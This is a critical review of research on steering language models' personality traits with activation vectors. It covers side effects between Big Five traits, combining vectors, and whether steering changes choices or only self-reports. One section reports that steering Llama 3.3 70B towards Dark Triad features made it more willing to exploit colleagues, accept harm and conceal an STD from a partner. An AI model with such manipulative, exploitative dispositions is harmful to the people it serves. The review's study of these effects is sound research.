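In *Do Personality Traits Interfere?*, Bhandari, Naseem and Nasim (2026) tested whether removing overlap makes the traits independent. They steered Llama 3 8B and Ministral 8B with directions computed from texts labelled high or low in each trait, and selected layers with the hybrid method from Bhandari's earlier study. The models answered interview-style questions from the Big Five Inventory, and GPT-4o-mini scored the answers from 1 to 5 on all five traits. Each result is the average score when steering towards the high pole minus the average when steering towards the low pole, so the largest possible change is 4.

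They compared the untouched vectors (C0) with five treatments. The figures are for Llama, and the cosines between traits ignore the sign:

| Version | Treatment | Largest cosine left between traits | Cosine with original vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| C0 | none | not listed | 1 |
| C1 | shrinks all overlaps together | 0 | 0.83 to 0.94 |
| C2 | removes overlaps one vector at a time | 0 | −1.00 to 0.63 |
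| C3 | removes overlaps only above a cosine of 0.5 | 0.47 | 0.63 to 1.00 |
| C4 | removes half of each overlap above 0.5 | 0.53 | 0.85 to 1.00 |
| C5 | removes all overlaps symmetrically | 0 | 0.83 to 0.94 |

The last column shows what the paper calls signal retention. It can be negative, so it appears to be a cosine. By its formula, C1 should leave some overlap, but it left none and gave nearly the same results as C5, so the study effectively compares five versions.

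The next table compares the untouched vectors with the fully orthogonal ones. In each cell, the first number is the change in the target trait and the second is the largest change in any other trait, with that trait's initial in brackets.

| Target | Llama, C0 | Llama, C5 | Ministral, C0 | Ministral, C5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | 3.1 / −3.5 (N) | 2.9 / −3.0 (N) | 3.3 / 3.3 (A) | 3.1 / 2.8 (A) |
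| Conscientiousness | 2.9 / −2.9 (N) | 2.9 / 2.6 (A) | 2.2 / −2.0 (N) | 2.4 / 2.0 (A) |
| Extraversion | 3.0 / −3.1 (N) | 3.0 / −2.5 (N) | 3.1 / 3.3 (A) | 3.3 / 3.0 (A) |
| Agreeableness | 3.3 / 2.8 (C) | 3.7 / −3.1 (N) | 2.7 / −3.3 (N) | 2.8 / −2.3 (N) |
| Neuroticism | 3.1 / −3.1 (A) | 3.2 / −3.1 (A) | 0.7 / −1.2 (E) | −0.1 / −1.1 (E) |

Steering openness in Llama with the original vector changed openness by 3.1 points and neuroticism by −3.5, so the side effect was larger than the intended change. After full orthogonalisation, the changes were 2.9 and −3.0. Averaged over Llama's five traits, the largest side effect fell only from 3.1 to 2.9, while the change in the target trait stayed at 3.1. Bhandari and colleagues conclude that orthogonal vectors do not give independent control of the traits.

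These averages seem to come from very few answers. Nearly all the published figures are multiples of a tenth when the target is openness, a ninth for conscientiousness and agreeableness, and an eighth for extraversion and neuroticism. The Big Five Inventory has ten, nine and eight questions for those traits respectively, so the model apparently answered only the questions about the trait being steered. One answer could then shift an average by up to half a point, which makes most differences between treatments too small to interpret. Side effects of three points are too large to plausibly be chance, but when openness was the target, the judge would have had to rate neuroticism from ten answers about subjects such as imagination and art.

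In Llama, the one-at-a-time treatment (C2) made steering work backwards for two traits, changing conscientiousness by −3.0 and extraversion by −3.1. According to the paper, the order of removal destroyed the meaning of the traits. A simpler explanation is that the calculation reversed some vectors, as standard software for it can do. A cosine of −1.00 with the original vector means that the direction was reversed. With the sign corrected, the conscientiousness vector gives the most selective steering in the study. It raises conscientiousness by 3.0 and changes openness, agreeableness and neuroticism by 0.2 or less, although it lowers extraversion by 2.3.

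Geometry may explain this. Removing overlaps one at a time makes each vector orthogonal to the original directions of all the traits before it. The symmetric method doesn't, as the two-dimensional example showed. The C5 vectors have cosines of 0.83 to 0.94 with their own original directions, so their cosines with the other traits' original directions must still typically be about 0.2 to 0.3. But C2 brought no comparable gain in Ministral, so the Llama result may not generalise.

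Orthogonalisation also seemed to make the text less fluent. For openness in Llama, fluency fell from 5.0 to about 4.4 when steering high and from 3.8 to about 2.8 when steering low. Extraversion had the largest drop, from 4.9 to 3.8 when steering high and from 4.3 to 3.6 when steering low. Bhandari and colleagues suggest that the traits share components that the model needs for fluent writing. However, the figures for the unorthogonalised vectors come from the earlier study, and for openness the partial treatments C3 and C4 reduced fluency about as much as C5. If removing shared components were the cause, removing less of them should have reduced fluency less, so part of the drop may come from another difference between the two studies.

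### Why orthogonal vectors can still act together

Two vectors can be orthogonal at the layer where a researcher adds them and still have similar effects, because later layers can combine them. Suppose one vector raises the first coordinate, another raises the second by the same amount, and a later layer uses the sum of these coordinates to determine how cheerful the text is. Adding either vector then makes the text more cheerful to the same degree.

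Steering one trait can also change others through the text the model generates. Each new word depends on the earlier ones, and in the training text, people who sound curious and eager may often sound friendly and relaxed too. If steering makes the opening of a reply more imaginative, the rest may become friendlier and more relaxed, even if the vector initially affected only openness.

Part of the effect may also come from the judge. GPT-4o-mini may rate an enthusiastic answer about art as low in neuroticism, even though the answer contains nothing about worry. It might also rate a muddled answer as less conscientious and more neurotic as well as less open, and the answers steered towards low openness were much less fluent than those steered towards high openness.

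The study rules out the possibility that the side effects come entirely from overlap between the five vectors at the point where they enter the model. It also shows that the judge can't account for all of them. With the C5 vectors, steering towards conscientiousness lowered extraversion by 1.1 points in Llama but raised it by 0.7 in Ministral. The same judge scored both models, so a fixed association between the two traits in its scoring can't explain the difference. The study can't separate the effects of mixing in later layers from those of traits occurring together in text, or measure how much the judge adds to either.

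Measuring the activations in later layers before the model writes its first word would help explain why other traits change. If the activations have already moved along the directions of those traits, the layers must be mixing the vectors, because the model has no steered text to continue yet. Human ratings of the same answers would give a separate check on the judge.

*PERSONA* concludes the opposite, that trait vectors are causally independent, but its test was much narrower and covered only one of the ten pairs of traits. It kept the outgoing vector at a coefficient of 1 and varied the compassionate vector from −1 to 2. Each step changed agreeableness by an average of 5.3 points out of 100 and extraversion by only 0.6, and the result was similar at five neighbouring layers. However, agreeableness was already at 91 without the compassionate vector, so that vector had little effect even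 on its own trait.

A pair such as nervousness and carelessness would be a harder test. Their vectors have a positive cosine similarity, which *PERSONA* attributes to texts in which anxious people lose concentration. The careless vector also has a very large effect on carelessness, so any side effect on nervousness should be easier to see.

### A single good–bad dimension

Bhandari and colleagues found that steering towards the socially desirable pole of one trait tends to move the other traits towards their desirable poles too. They describe this as movement along a "broader social axis". The table shows the changes in Llama with the C5 vectors. The numbers in brackets are the correlations between the same traits in people, from *Psychometric Evaluation of Chinese-Language 44-Item and 10-Item Big Five Personality Inventories*.

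| Steered trait | Openness | Conscient. | Extraversion | Agreeableness | Neuroticism |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | 2.9 | 1.9 (0.19) | 3.0 (0.41) | 2.7 (0.25) | −3.0 (−0.13) |
| Conscientiousness | 1.4 (0.19) | 2.9 | −1.1 (0.27) | 2.6 (0.37) | −2.0 (−0.41) |
| Extraversion | 1.9 (0.41) | −0.4 (0.27) | 3.0 | 1.2 (0.31) | −2.5 (−0.49) |
| Agreeableness | 2.9 (0.25) | 2.8 (0.37) | 2.4 (0.31) | 3.7 | −3.1 (−0.42) |
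| Neuroticism | −1.4 (−0.13) | −2.5 (−0.41) | −1.6 (−0.49) | −3.1 (−0.42) | 3.2 |

If steering moved all five traits along a single good–bad dimension, we could predict the sign of each of the 20 side effects. Those predictions are correct for 18 side effects in Llama and all 20 in Ministral. A single pattern of changes, scaled up or down for each vector, also accounts for about 88% of the squared changes across the whole table in Llama and 94% in Ministral. If the five traits were independent and equally steerable, it would account for only 20%.

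A general dimension explains most of the results. The two exceptions in Llama are that steering towards conscientiousness lowered extraversion and steering towards extraversion lowered conscientiousness. This makes sense if the model associates conscientiousness with being careful and quiet. The dimension might be something other than goodness, such as enthusiasm or writing quality, since these would produce many of the same results.

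Human traits correlate in the same directions, and some psychologists extract a general factor of personality from them. *The General Factor of Personality as Ego-Resiliency* draws on a meta-analysis of 212 correlation tables from articles published between 2000 and 2008. The factor's meaning is disputed because it may partly reflect how flatteringly people describe themselves. Bäckström and Björklund found little support for such broad factors when they used neutrally worded scales.

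The human pattern differs most clearly from the models' pattern for openness. In *Beyond metacognition*, openness loaded only 0.11 on the general factor, compared with 0.55 to 0.64 for conscientiousness, extraversion and agreeableness, and −0.67 for neuroticism. *Resting-State Functional Brain Connectivity Best Predicts the Personality Dimension of Openness* also found, in a sample of 884 people, that openness correlated most weakly with the other traits. The correlation between openness and neuroticism was −0.13 in the Chinese sample and zero in the Japanese data of *Who excels in online learning in Japan?*. Yet steering openness in Llama changed neuroticism about as much as it changed openness.

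A correlation across people and a side effect of steering are different quantities, so their sizes aren't directly comparable. Still, openness isn't the easiest trait to change without affecting neuroticism, as it should be if the model had only learned how traits go together in people. This suggests that the overlap has an additional source. The likely ones are contrastive data that compare good behaviour with bad, chat training that rewards the desirable ends of all the traits together, and a judge whose trait scores reflect its overall rating of the answer.

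Blas and colleagues found a less uniform pattern when they increased the steering strength in ten steps in 13 models and measured all five traits at each step. The traits not being steered changed roughly linearly with steering strength in only 56% of cases, far less often than the target trait did. They compared these side effects with the Big Two, a theory that groups agreeableness, conscientiousness and low neuroticism into "stability", and extraversion and openness into "plasticity".

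The theory predicts that agreeableness and conscientiousness move together, which happened in ten models, and that neuroticism and conscientiousness move in opposite directions, which happened in only one. No model matched all of the theory's predictions. The criterion was strict, because a pair had to move as predicted whichever trait was steered and in whichever direction. Blas and colleagues also appear to have scored these replies with small classifiers that detect each trait's typical wording, instead of a judge model. A good–bad dimension might look weaker with that method because each classifier covers only one trait and can't take into account the overall impression the speaker gives.

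### The nearly orthogonal directions in Llama 3.3 70B

Frising and Balcells found that their regression directions for the five traits were nearly orthogonal. This is only weak evidence that the model represents the traits separately, so it is compatible with large side effects on other traits. Regression tends to leave out what correlated traits share, and random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are nearly orthogonal anyway.

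Their data may also have contributed. The 406 fictional characters include Hannibal Lecter, and fiction has many characters who are both highly organised and cruel. Good traits may accompany other good traits, and bad traits other bad ones, less often in such a set than in the texts that Bhandari and colleagues used.

Frising and Balcells dismissed the one direction that was similar for all five traits, the direction of greatest variance, partly because it was almost orthogonal to the regression directions. But it could still be related to every trait. With far more coordinates than data points, regression can fit every score exactly, and it may do so by giving large weights to directions in which the activations hardly vary. A direction with a lot of variation could then make up very little of each regression vector even if it were related to the traits. Checking whether the characters'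 positions along this direction correlate with their trait scores would settle whether it is.

Frising and Balcells report that steering along this direction didn't work, which is better evidence against it being a general personality dimension. But they did not report steering one trait and measuring the other four, so their results don't show whether the nearly orthogonal directions can control each trait separately. The C5 vectors in Llama 3 8B were exactly orthogonal and still had side effects of about three points. Frising and Balcells leave open whether personality consists of several independent factors or of one shared structure with small deviations.

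### Steering several traits at once

Even if side effects can't be removed, a well-chosen combination of vectors may still produce the desired personality. In *PERSONA*, adding the outgoing vector and subtracting the compassionate one kept extraversion high while reducing agreeableness, on scenarios based on a 44-item questionnaire.

*Controllable and explainable personality sliders for LLMs at inference time* (March 2026) instead trains the vectors to work together, using a method called Sequential Adaptive Steering. It uses the weights of classifiers as steering vectors and adds each one at a different layer. The first classifier learns to separate texts high and low in its trait from ordinary activations. The second learns from a mixture of ordinary activations and activations shifted by random amounts of the first vector, and each later classifier learns from activations shifted by all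 the earlier vectors.

The random shifts discourage overlap. If the extraversion vector changes the first coordinate by a random amount during training, that coordinate becomes a poor guide to whether a text is high or low in openness, so the openness classifier relies more on the second coordinate. This has much the same effect as subtracting the projection. Unlike ordinary orthogonalisation, it also trains the classifier to ignore whatever the layers in between have turned the extraversion vector into, because the shifted activations have passed through those layers.

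The main test steered Llama 3 8B toward high extraversion, high neuroticism and low agreeableness. GPT-4 scored the model's short answers to the questionnaire on a scale from 1 to 5. Perplexity measures how unpredictable a text is to a language model, and a large rise usually means the text is becoming incoherent.

| Method | Extraversion | Neuroticism | Agreeableness | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
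| No steering | 3.50 | 2.88 | 4.00 | 9.95 |
| Separately trained vectors | 3.62 | 3.10 | 3.61 | 27.16 |
| Sequential Adaptive Steering | 4.20 | 4.10 | 2.62 | 14.54 |
| Same, at random layers | 3.30 | 2.92 | 3.83 | 14.79 |

The method moved all three traits by at least 0.7 points, while the separately trained vectors had little effect on them and nearly tripled perplexity. The combination is a reasonable test because high extraversion and high neuroticism rarely occur together in people, and a vector that only made the model nastier would probably not have raised extraversion. But choosing good layers mattered as much as the training, since the same method failed at randomly chosen layers.

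The evidence for independent control is weaker. The paper tests only one combination of traits, though in both a Mistral and a Qwen model, and the table omits the two traits that were supposed to stay neutral. One of the printed examples suggests that they may not have stayed neutral. When asked whether it has few artistic interests, a question about openness, the steered model calls itself "a total diva" who always has to be the star of the show. The comparison also uses only classifier weights, which tend to steer less well than mean differences, so it can't show whether mean differences would need the special training. The paper also warns that each additional trait reduces how strongly one can safely steer the others.

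In *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation*, Subbiah, Hall and McKeown (2026) found the same problem with writing styles such as formality and sarcasm. They combined two vectors in five ways, and in every case the styles were 16 to 40 points (out of 100) weaker than when steered alone. Orthogonalising the vectors reduced the loss to 16 points in a Llama model, but the text's average coherence was only 56 out of 100. Averaging vectors of equal length kept the text more coherent but often let one style dominate. With four vectors, most methods either had no measurable effect on the requested styles or weakened them.

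Zeng and colleagues tested many more combinations. They took the 19 general traits from their 53-trait map, which include the Big Five, and steered Qwen3-8B with each of the 171 possible pairs. They applied both vectors at layer 20 with a coefficient of 2.5. They called a pair constructive if both traits scored at least 50 out of 100 and neither scored more than 20 points lower than when steered alone. They called it dominant if one trait stayed at 50 or above while the other lost more than 20 points, and destructive if both lost more than 20.

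| Pair | Constructive | Dominant | Destructive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both traits natural | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| One natural, one steerable | 26 | 22 | 0 |
| Both traits steerable | 35 | 45 | 40 |
| All pairs | 64 | 67 | 40 |

Natural traits are those the model already shows strongly without steering. Zeng and colleagues call them anchors because no pair that included one was destructive. This follows partly from the definitions, since a trait that is present by default doesn't depend on its vector. For someone who wants to add two traits the model doesn't normally show, the most relevant pairs are those in which both traits are steerable, and only 35 of those 120 pairs (29%) worked.

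Conflict between traits may not be the main reason for the failures. The destructive pairs, which failed completely, include anger with evil and evil with sarcasm, and these traits hardly contradict each other. The vectors in destructive pairs also overlapped the most, with an average cosine similarity of 0.24, compared with 0.13 for constructive pairs and −0.02 for dominant ones. Two vectors of equal length with a cosine of 0.24 add up to a vector 57% longer than either. Each vector was already at the highest coefficient tested, so the combined steering may have been too strong for many of these pairs.

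Even the 64 constructive pairs don't show that traits can be changed separately. Zeng and colleagues scored only the two traits they were steering in each pair, so the other 17 could have changed as well.

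## Whether steering changes behaviour or only test answers

A model steered towards extraversion could agree more strongly with questionnaire statements such as "I am the life of the party", write in a livelier tone, or choose a party over a quiet evening. One of these changes doesn't guarantee the others. Frising and Balcells's directions, for example, shifted questionnaire answers but had little visible effect on open-ended writing. Similarly, *The Personality Illusion* (2025) found that persona prompts changed how models described themselves but didn't change their behaviour in the way that research on people would predict.

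Choices matter most for a model that gives advice or carries out tasks, and they are the hardest of the three to test. Most studies of "behaviour" have the model pick from written options or rate what it would do. This is closer to behaviour than self-description is, because the model has to respond to a particular situation, but it is not the same as observing what the model does.

### One feature and many social skills

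Zhang and colleagues make the boldest claim about behaviour, reporting that steering with a single personality feature shifts many behaviours at once, in the pattern that human personality research predicts. They call this "functional faithfulness". Their evidence comes from *SocialEval* (2025), a benchmark of branching stories written by screenwriters. At each branch, the model has to choose what the protagonist says from several lines that show different interpersonal abilities. The stories cover 32 abilities, including teamwork and anger management.

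Zhang and colleagues report the model's accuracy on each ability, so every question has a correct answer. A model could pick the line that shows good anger management without being likely to write such a line itself. The benchmark therefore tests social skill more than it measures how the model tends to behave.

The table compares some of the scores with and without steering. The teamwork scores come from Zhang and colleagues' July 2026 paper on the same experiment.

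| Feature | Ability | Subtracted | Unsteered | Added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreeableness | Anger management | 0.29 | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| Agreeableness | Ethical competence | 0.44 | 0.46 | 0.46 |
| Agreeableness | Social warmth | 0.49 | 0.50 | 0.51 |
| Neuroticism | Social warmth | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.56 |
| Neuroticism | Creative skill | 0.48 | 0.63 | 0.72 |
| Openness | Creative skill | 0.60 | 0.63 | 0.63 |
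| Extraversion | Teamwork | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.57 |
| Extraversion | Expressive skill | 0.41 | 0.45 | 0.52 |

Adding the agreeableness feature left the scores for anger management and ethical competence unchanged, and only subtracting it changed them. The January paper still says that agreeableness improves both abilities, while the July paper more carefully describes the improvement as "relative to negative steering". Of the ten abilities listed for agreeableness, only social warmth rose above its unsteered level, and the fractions suggest that the model gave 42 correct answers both times, out of 84 without steering and 83 with it.

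Steering towards neuroticism raised social warmth ten times as much as steering towards agreeableness did. Zhang and colleagues suggest that neuroticism makes the model more emotionally expressive, which is possible, but the result is hardly what one would expect from research on humans. Neuroticism also raised creative skill. Openness did not change it, although the January paper describes creative skill as the most notable gain from openness.

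The January paper's summary lists nine abilities as improved by steering. Compared with the unsteered model, four improved, three stayed the same, and teamwork got worse. The ninth, goal regulation under conscientiousness, has no row in the table. The summary is more accurate about the declines it lists. For example, adding neuroticism did reduce rule-following.

### How the displayed abilities were chosen

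Five traits and 32 abilities give 160 possible results. The January tables show 62 of them, labelled "characteristic", without a rule for what counts as characteristic. The missing rule matters because many abilities have very few questions, so some of the 32 scores for each trait will move in the expected direction by chance. The scores for artistic skill under extraversion appear to be 6, 8 and 10 correct answers out of 13, and organisational skill seems to have only 11 questions.

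Human personality research is also extensive enough to explain many different results after the fact. Three of the features had the same effect on three abilities:

| Ability | Unsteered | Agreeableness (subtracted / added) | Extraversion (subtracted / added) | Neuroticism (subtracted / added) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detail management | 0.50 | 0.54 / 0.37 | 0.57 / 0.41 | 0.63 / 0.49 |
| Goal regulation | 0.39 | 0.41 / 0.35 | 0.45 / 0.29 | 0.45 / 0.35 |
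| Decision-making | 0.47 | 0.49 / 0.42 | 0.54 / 0.46 | 0.47 / 0.42 |

Zhang and colleagues explain the declines differently for each trait, suggesting that agreeable people are less concerned with their own agency, extraverts dislike prolonged solitary focus, and neurotic people have weaker self-control under stress. A single explanation may be enough, because all three features are active on emotional words, such as "empathy", "enthusiasm" and "overwhelmed". Adding any of them might make the model choose the more emotional answer, which is rarely the right one on a question about details. The openness feature, which is active on words such as "unconventional", slightly raised detail management.

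The July paper shows 67 results, but four of its new rows for neuroticism are identical to the extraversion rows to four decimal places, both when the feature is added and when it is subtracted. This is probably a copying error. A better test would be to have psychologists predict the direction of all 160 changes before seeing any results, and then to count the correct predictions. The current evidence shows that these features affect which lines the model picks, but only weakly supports the claim that the changes follow the human pattern.

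### Steering towards the Dark Triad

In *Exploitation Without Deception*, Berg and Lulla (2026) more directly compared a model's self-description with its responses to situations. They steered Llama 3.3 70B towards the Dark Triad traits of Machiavellianism (calculated manipulation), narcissism (grandiosity and entitlement) and psychopathy (callousness and impulsiveness).

To find features, the researchers had the model respond to 140 questionnaire statements, first as a manipulative person and then as a kind and honest one. They kept the three features that best distinguished the manipulative replies from the kind and honest ones. These features were labelled manipulation and control, disregard for societal expectations, and acting without consequences. For comparison, the researchers also chose three features by searching the labels for words such as "narcissistic". In a separate condition,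 they gave the model a Machiavellian prompt without steering it.

The first two score columns below use a scale from 1 to 5, where higher is darker. The last column gives the share of moral dilemmas in which the model accepted causing harm, first when the harm would achieve little and then when it would achieve a lot.

| Condition | Self-description | Described situations | Harm accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
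| No steering | 2.56 | 1.38 | 20% / 20% |
| Features from contrasting replies, added | 3.31 | 2.15 | 48% / 50% |
| Same features, subtracted | 2.51 | 1.33 | 40% / 36% |
| Features from label search, added | 2.96 | 1.33 | 46% / 56% |
| Machiavellian prompt | 4.66 | 4.83 | 40% / 50% |

The features from contrasting replies changed both the model's self-description and its answers about situations. The model became much more willing to report a colleague's error for its own advantage and to claim credit for a team's work, with both items rising from 2 to 4. The features from the label search made the model describe itself as darker but didn't affect its answers about situations. Berg and Lulla conclude that the way researchers find a feature determines whether it affects behaviour or only self-report.

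This warning is useful, but the evidence for it is mixed. The label-search features raised acceptance of harm in the dilemmas about as much as the other features did. Subtracting the contrastive features also raised it, so part of the increase may come from strong steering in any direction. Berg and Lulla also chose the number of features and the steering strength by testing the contrastive features on the same two questionnaires, then used those settings for the label-search features without tuning them separately.

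The test of described situations is also a questionnaire. Its twelve items describe particular situations, such as a public insult, but the model only rates them. The system prompt told the model that it was taking a personality questionnaire and had to answer with a single digit.

### What an effect size of 10.62 means

Berg and Lulla report an effect size of 10.62 for the change in answers about situations. This is Cohen's d, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation:

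d = (2.15 − 1.38) / 0.073 ≈ 10.6

The d of 10.62 means that the change was highly repeatable, but it is little guide to the change's size. Psychologists usually call a d of 0.8 large, but in a study of people, the standard deviation measures how much people differ from each other. Here it measures how much the average score varied over five runs of the same model on the same twelve items. This variation is tiny because a language model tends to give the same digit each time, so even a small change in the score can produce a large d.

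The score rose by 0.77 points, about a fifth of the scale's range. In a group of people whose scores had a standard deviation of 0.6, the same rise would have an effect size (d) of 1.3. Less random sampling would raise the model's d further, even if its average answers stayed the same. For the Machiavellian prompt, d is already 107.

The same problem affects the finding about empathy. Steering raised callousness from 1.77 to 3.73, while cognitive empathy, the ability to recognise what others feel, fell from 3.92 to 3.50. Berg and Lulla describe cognitive empathy as intact and compare this pattern with that of people high in Dark Triad traits, who understand others' feelings but don't share them. The fall is small compared with the rise in callousness, but its effect size, calculated in the same way, is about 10. An effect size that large can't indicate a dramatic change in one case and no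 real change in the other.

A better measure of uncertainty would treat the situations as the sample, because we want to know whether the effect would carry over to new ones. With only twelve situations, the uncertainty would be much larger.

### Whether deception stayed the same

Surprisingly, steering didn't change how deceptive the model was. Two of the twelve items concern deception, one about letting a colleague take the blame and the other about hiding a car's defect from a buyer. The model gave both the lowest possible score with and without steering. Berg and Lulla also used a game in which the model sees the payoffs of two options and tells a trusting player which one to choose. Its answers were the same in every condition. They suggest that safety training may have protected the model against lying more than against exploiting people.

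The game provides little evidence about whether steering changes behaviour. Even the Machiavellian prompt, which pushed the other scores close to their maximum, left the model's answers unchanged. When Berg and Lulla swapped the payoffs of the two options, the model still recommended the same option. Its recommendation apparently didn't depend on who would gain, so the game wasn't measuring whether the model would lie for profit.

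The two questionnaire items on deception are better evidence. With the Machiavellian prompt, the twelve items averaged 4.83, so their total was two points below the maximum. If all the answers were valid, both deception items must have scored at least 3. The model could therefore give darker answers to them, but steering at this strength didn't produce any.

Steering did make the model more willing to let a misunderstanding continue when the model benefited. Its score on that item rose from 2.0 to 3.6, but Berg and Lulla count the item as exploitation. In one of the dilemmas, steering also made the model accept hiding a sexually transmitted disease from a partner, which is plainly deceptive. The results fit the narrower claim that steering increased some kinds of dishonesty and left others unchanged.

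The three features had somewhat different effects on their own. The manipulation feature raised scores on the exploitation items without affecting aggression, while the feature for acting without consequences also raised aggression and callousness. The separate rises of 0.19, 0.34 and 0.32 add up to 0.85, slightly more than the combined rise of 0.77, although Berg and Lulla say that the combined effect exceeded the sum.

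### Choices between two sensible options

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Your LLM, Your Style*, built a much larger test of choices. They had Claude Opus 4.6 write 3,200 scenarios, each with two options a sensible person might choose. In one, six bags of groceries lie mixed together on the kitchen counter and floor. The model can leave everything in the bags and find things as it needs them, or sort the groceries first.

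The scenarios cover 20 behavioural patterns from existing questionnaires:

| Area | Patterns |
|---|---|
| Conscientiousness | organisation, productiveness, responsibility |
| Risk-taking | financial, ethical, health and safety, recreational, social |
| Compliance | yielding to pressure, obedience, seeking acceptance |
| Honesty and humility | sincerity, fairness, greed avoidance, modesty |
| Impulsiveness | acting rashly when upset, acting rashly when excited, lack of planning, lack of perseverance, sensation seeking |

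Only the first row consists of Big Five facets, so the study doesn't directly test extraversion, agreeableness or openness. Each pattern appears in four settings, with 40 scenarios in each. The model makes a choice in the first person, advises a user on everyday life, advises on how to approach a task, or carries out a task itself.

Making both options sensible should prevent the model from picking the nicer one, a problem in much of the contrastive data for personality steering. This probably works for groceries but is less convincing for fairness, where one option involves taking an unfair advantage that nobody is likely to notice. Without steering, seven models chose the riskier or less careful option only 21.3% of the time on average. This may reflect a real preference for caution, or it may mean that the two options were not equally acceptable.

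Liu and colleagues compared the choices with the models' answers to the original questionnaires. On a scale from 0 to 100, the average gap was 22.7 points, and a fifth of the gaps were at least 40 points. The largest, 47.5 points, was for acting rashly when upset. The questionnaire answers often indicated more of this impulsiveness than the choices did.

These gaps are hard to interpret because the two scores measure different things. A model that rates itself 4 out of 5 for tidiness scores 75 out of 100 on the questionnaire. If it then chooses the tidy option every time, its behaviour score is 100, a gap of 25 points even though its self-description was reasonable. It would be more informative to check whether the models that rate themselves tidiest also make the tidiest choices. People's self-reports also predict their behaviour poorly, with Liu and colleagues citing correlations of only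 about 0 to 0.20 between the two.

The models' choices were consistent within a setting. When Liu and colleagues split the scenarios in half and calculated each model's 20 scores separately for each half, the two sets of scores had an average correlation of 0.93. The average correlation between different settings was 0.76. The two advice settings correlated most strongly, at 0.89, while first-person choices and task execution correlated at only 0.63. This means a model's first-person scores account for about 40% of the variation in its scores when it carries out tasks.

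Chance can't explain much of this difference, because the scores were so consistent within each setting. What the model says it would do in a test is therefore an imperfect guide to what it does when given a job. The same caution applies to the TRAIT benchmark, which tests only advice.

### Steering the choices

Liu and colleagues then computed a direction for each pattern from 40 contrastive pairs, using only first-person scenarios, and steered seven models on new scenarios. Steering one way raised the share of riskier choices from 21.3% to 82.7%, and steering the other way lowered it to 9.6%. Only 0.1% of the answers were impossible to interpret. This is the strongest evidence so far that a steering vector can change choices as well as self-descriptions.

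The directions also worked outside the setting they came from. The difference between steering up and steering down was 79.6 percentage points for first-person choices, 71.6 for everyday advice, 73.8 for task advice and 67.4 for carrying out tasks. The effect was only slightly weaker for tasks, even though a model's unsteered choices in tasks often differed considerably from its first-person ones.

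The effect of steering depended heavily on the layer. In five patterns tested in Llama 3.1 8B, steering at layers 8 to 12 changed the share of riskier choices by 82 to 89 percentage points on average, but steering after layer 14 changed it by less than 30. The effective layers were deeper in the Qwen and Gemma models.

All these figures come from choices between two prepared options. They don't show whether a steered model would leave the groceries in their bags if it could take any action, or whether it would keep to a chosen approach over a long task.

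### The same choice for a different reason

Each of Liu and colleagues' examples contains a short rationale for one of the options, followed by a response. They constructed each rationale in advance to explain why the option is attractive, so it is not the steered model's own reasoning. They computed one direction from activations on the rationales and another from activations on the responses, and the two had an average cosine similarity of only 0.37.

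In the groceries scenario, both directions made Llama 3.1 8B leave everything in the bags. With the direction from the rationales, the model wrote that this felt "more spontaneous and flexible". With the direction from the responses, it wrote that it was "not really in the mood" to unpack and that searching through the bags later was no big deal. The first reply expresses the preference for improvising that the pattern was meant to capture, but the second expresses apathy.

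Liu and colleagues call this trait drift, and report that directions from responses are more prone to it. In other cases, accepting calculated risks turned into romanticising danger, and giving up on a tedious task turned into general laziness. They also trained a sparse autoencoder and compared its features with the directions for organisation. The direction from rationales matched a feature for improvisation, while the direction from responses matched one for indifference.

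The comparison somewhat favours the rationales because they state the intended motive outright, so a vector computed from them should make the model more likely to mention it. The model made the same choice in both cases but explained it differently. Trait drift might therefore be a difference in tone with no effect on behaviour.

But the two directions should lead to different choices elsewhere. An apathetic model would also do the minimum at work and abandon long tasks, while a spontaneous one might not. Steering with both organisation directions in the productiveness and perseverance scenarios would show how much the drift matters in practice. If it matters, it also affects ordinary personality vectors, since most researchers compute them from responses.

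### How much depends on the situation

In psychology, a trait is a tendency that appears across many situations, though not always in the same form. An agreeable person may comfort a friend in one situation and accept a compromise in another. In their July paper, Zhang and colleagues use the psychologist David Funder's framework, which explains personality through the relations between persons, situations and behaviours. They treat a sparse feature as the "person", the TRAIT scenarios as the situations and the SocialEval answers as the behaviour, and conclude that the features express traits consistently across situations.

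The paper isn't independent evidence, since it repeats the January results. The TRAIT scores are also averages, which can hide a lot of inconsistency. Extraversion rose from 0.45 to 0.66, so the model may have become a little more extraverted in every scenario or completely changed its answer in about a fifth of them. The selection of features didn't require consistency either, since a candidate feature qualified if steering with it worked on at least one of six test questions.

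Wei, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Static Personas*, looked inside the model for signs that the expression of a trait depends on the situation. They ran the model on questions from 30 topics, such as family or music, with prompts for opposite ends of each Big Five trait. For each topic, they selected the neurons whose chance of being active differed by more than ten percentage points between the two prompts. The largest differences between topics within one trait were about as big as the differences between traits.

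This suggests that a single direction for a trait such as conscientiousness averages over patterns that vary considerably by topic. However, the comparison uses the most extreme topics and the general patterns for each trait, and it relies on a simplified plot of the neurons' activity, so it doesn't show that a typical change of topic matters as much as a change of trait.

Taking topics into account improved steering only slightly. Wei and colleagues built a method that compares each new question with the 30 topics and gives more weight to neurons from the most similar ones. A judge model scored open-ended answers on a scale where 6 means no effect and 10 is the maximum. The method averaged 9.59 on an existing set of questions, compared with 9.43 for the earlier neuron method by Deng and colleagues, which ignores topics. On a new set designed to cover more situations, the scores were 9.26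 and 9.09. Five human raters also ranked the new method first more often than any of the three alternatives. These results measure how strongly the answers express a trait, so they provide little evidence about the model's choices.

Some topics seemed to weaken or strengthen particular traits even with this method. Questions about history and nostalgia had the largest effect, reducing neuroticism by 1.64 standard deviations, and Wei and colleagues suggest that factual topics lead to calmer answers. But each topic had only three questions per trait, and with 30 topics, chance alone would probably produce extremes of 0.8 standard deviations or more. Several of the other reported effects are about that size.

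### From short questions to emails and summaries

A steering vector's effect may also depend on the kind of text the model is writing. Subbiah and colleagues tested this with 36 writing styles. They computed the vectors from answers to short questions, such as how to improve at public speaking, then used the same vectors and settings while the model summarised documents and wrote emails.

Many styles became much weaker, more often in summaries than in emails. Subbiah and colleagues suggest that summaries are usually impersonal, so a distinctive style is less natural in them. Writing in the second person and organising text under headings transferred poorly in both models tested. A few styles became stronger, most clearly tweet style, which had been among the weakest on the original questions.

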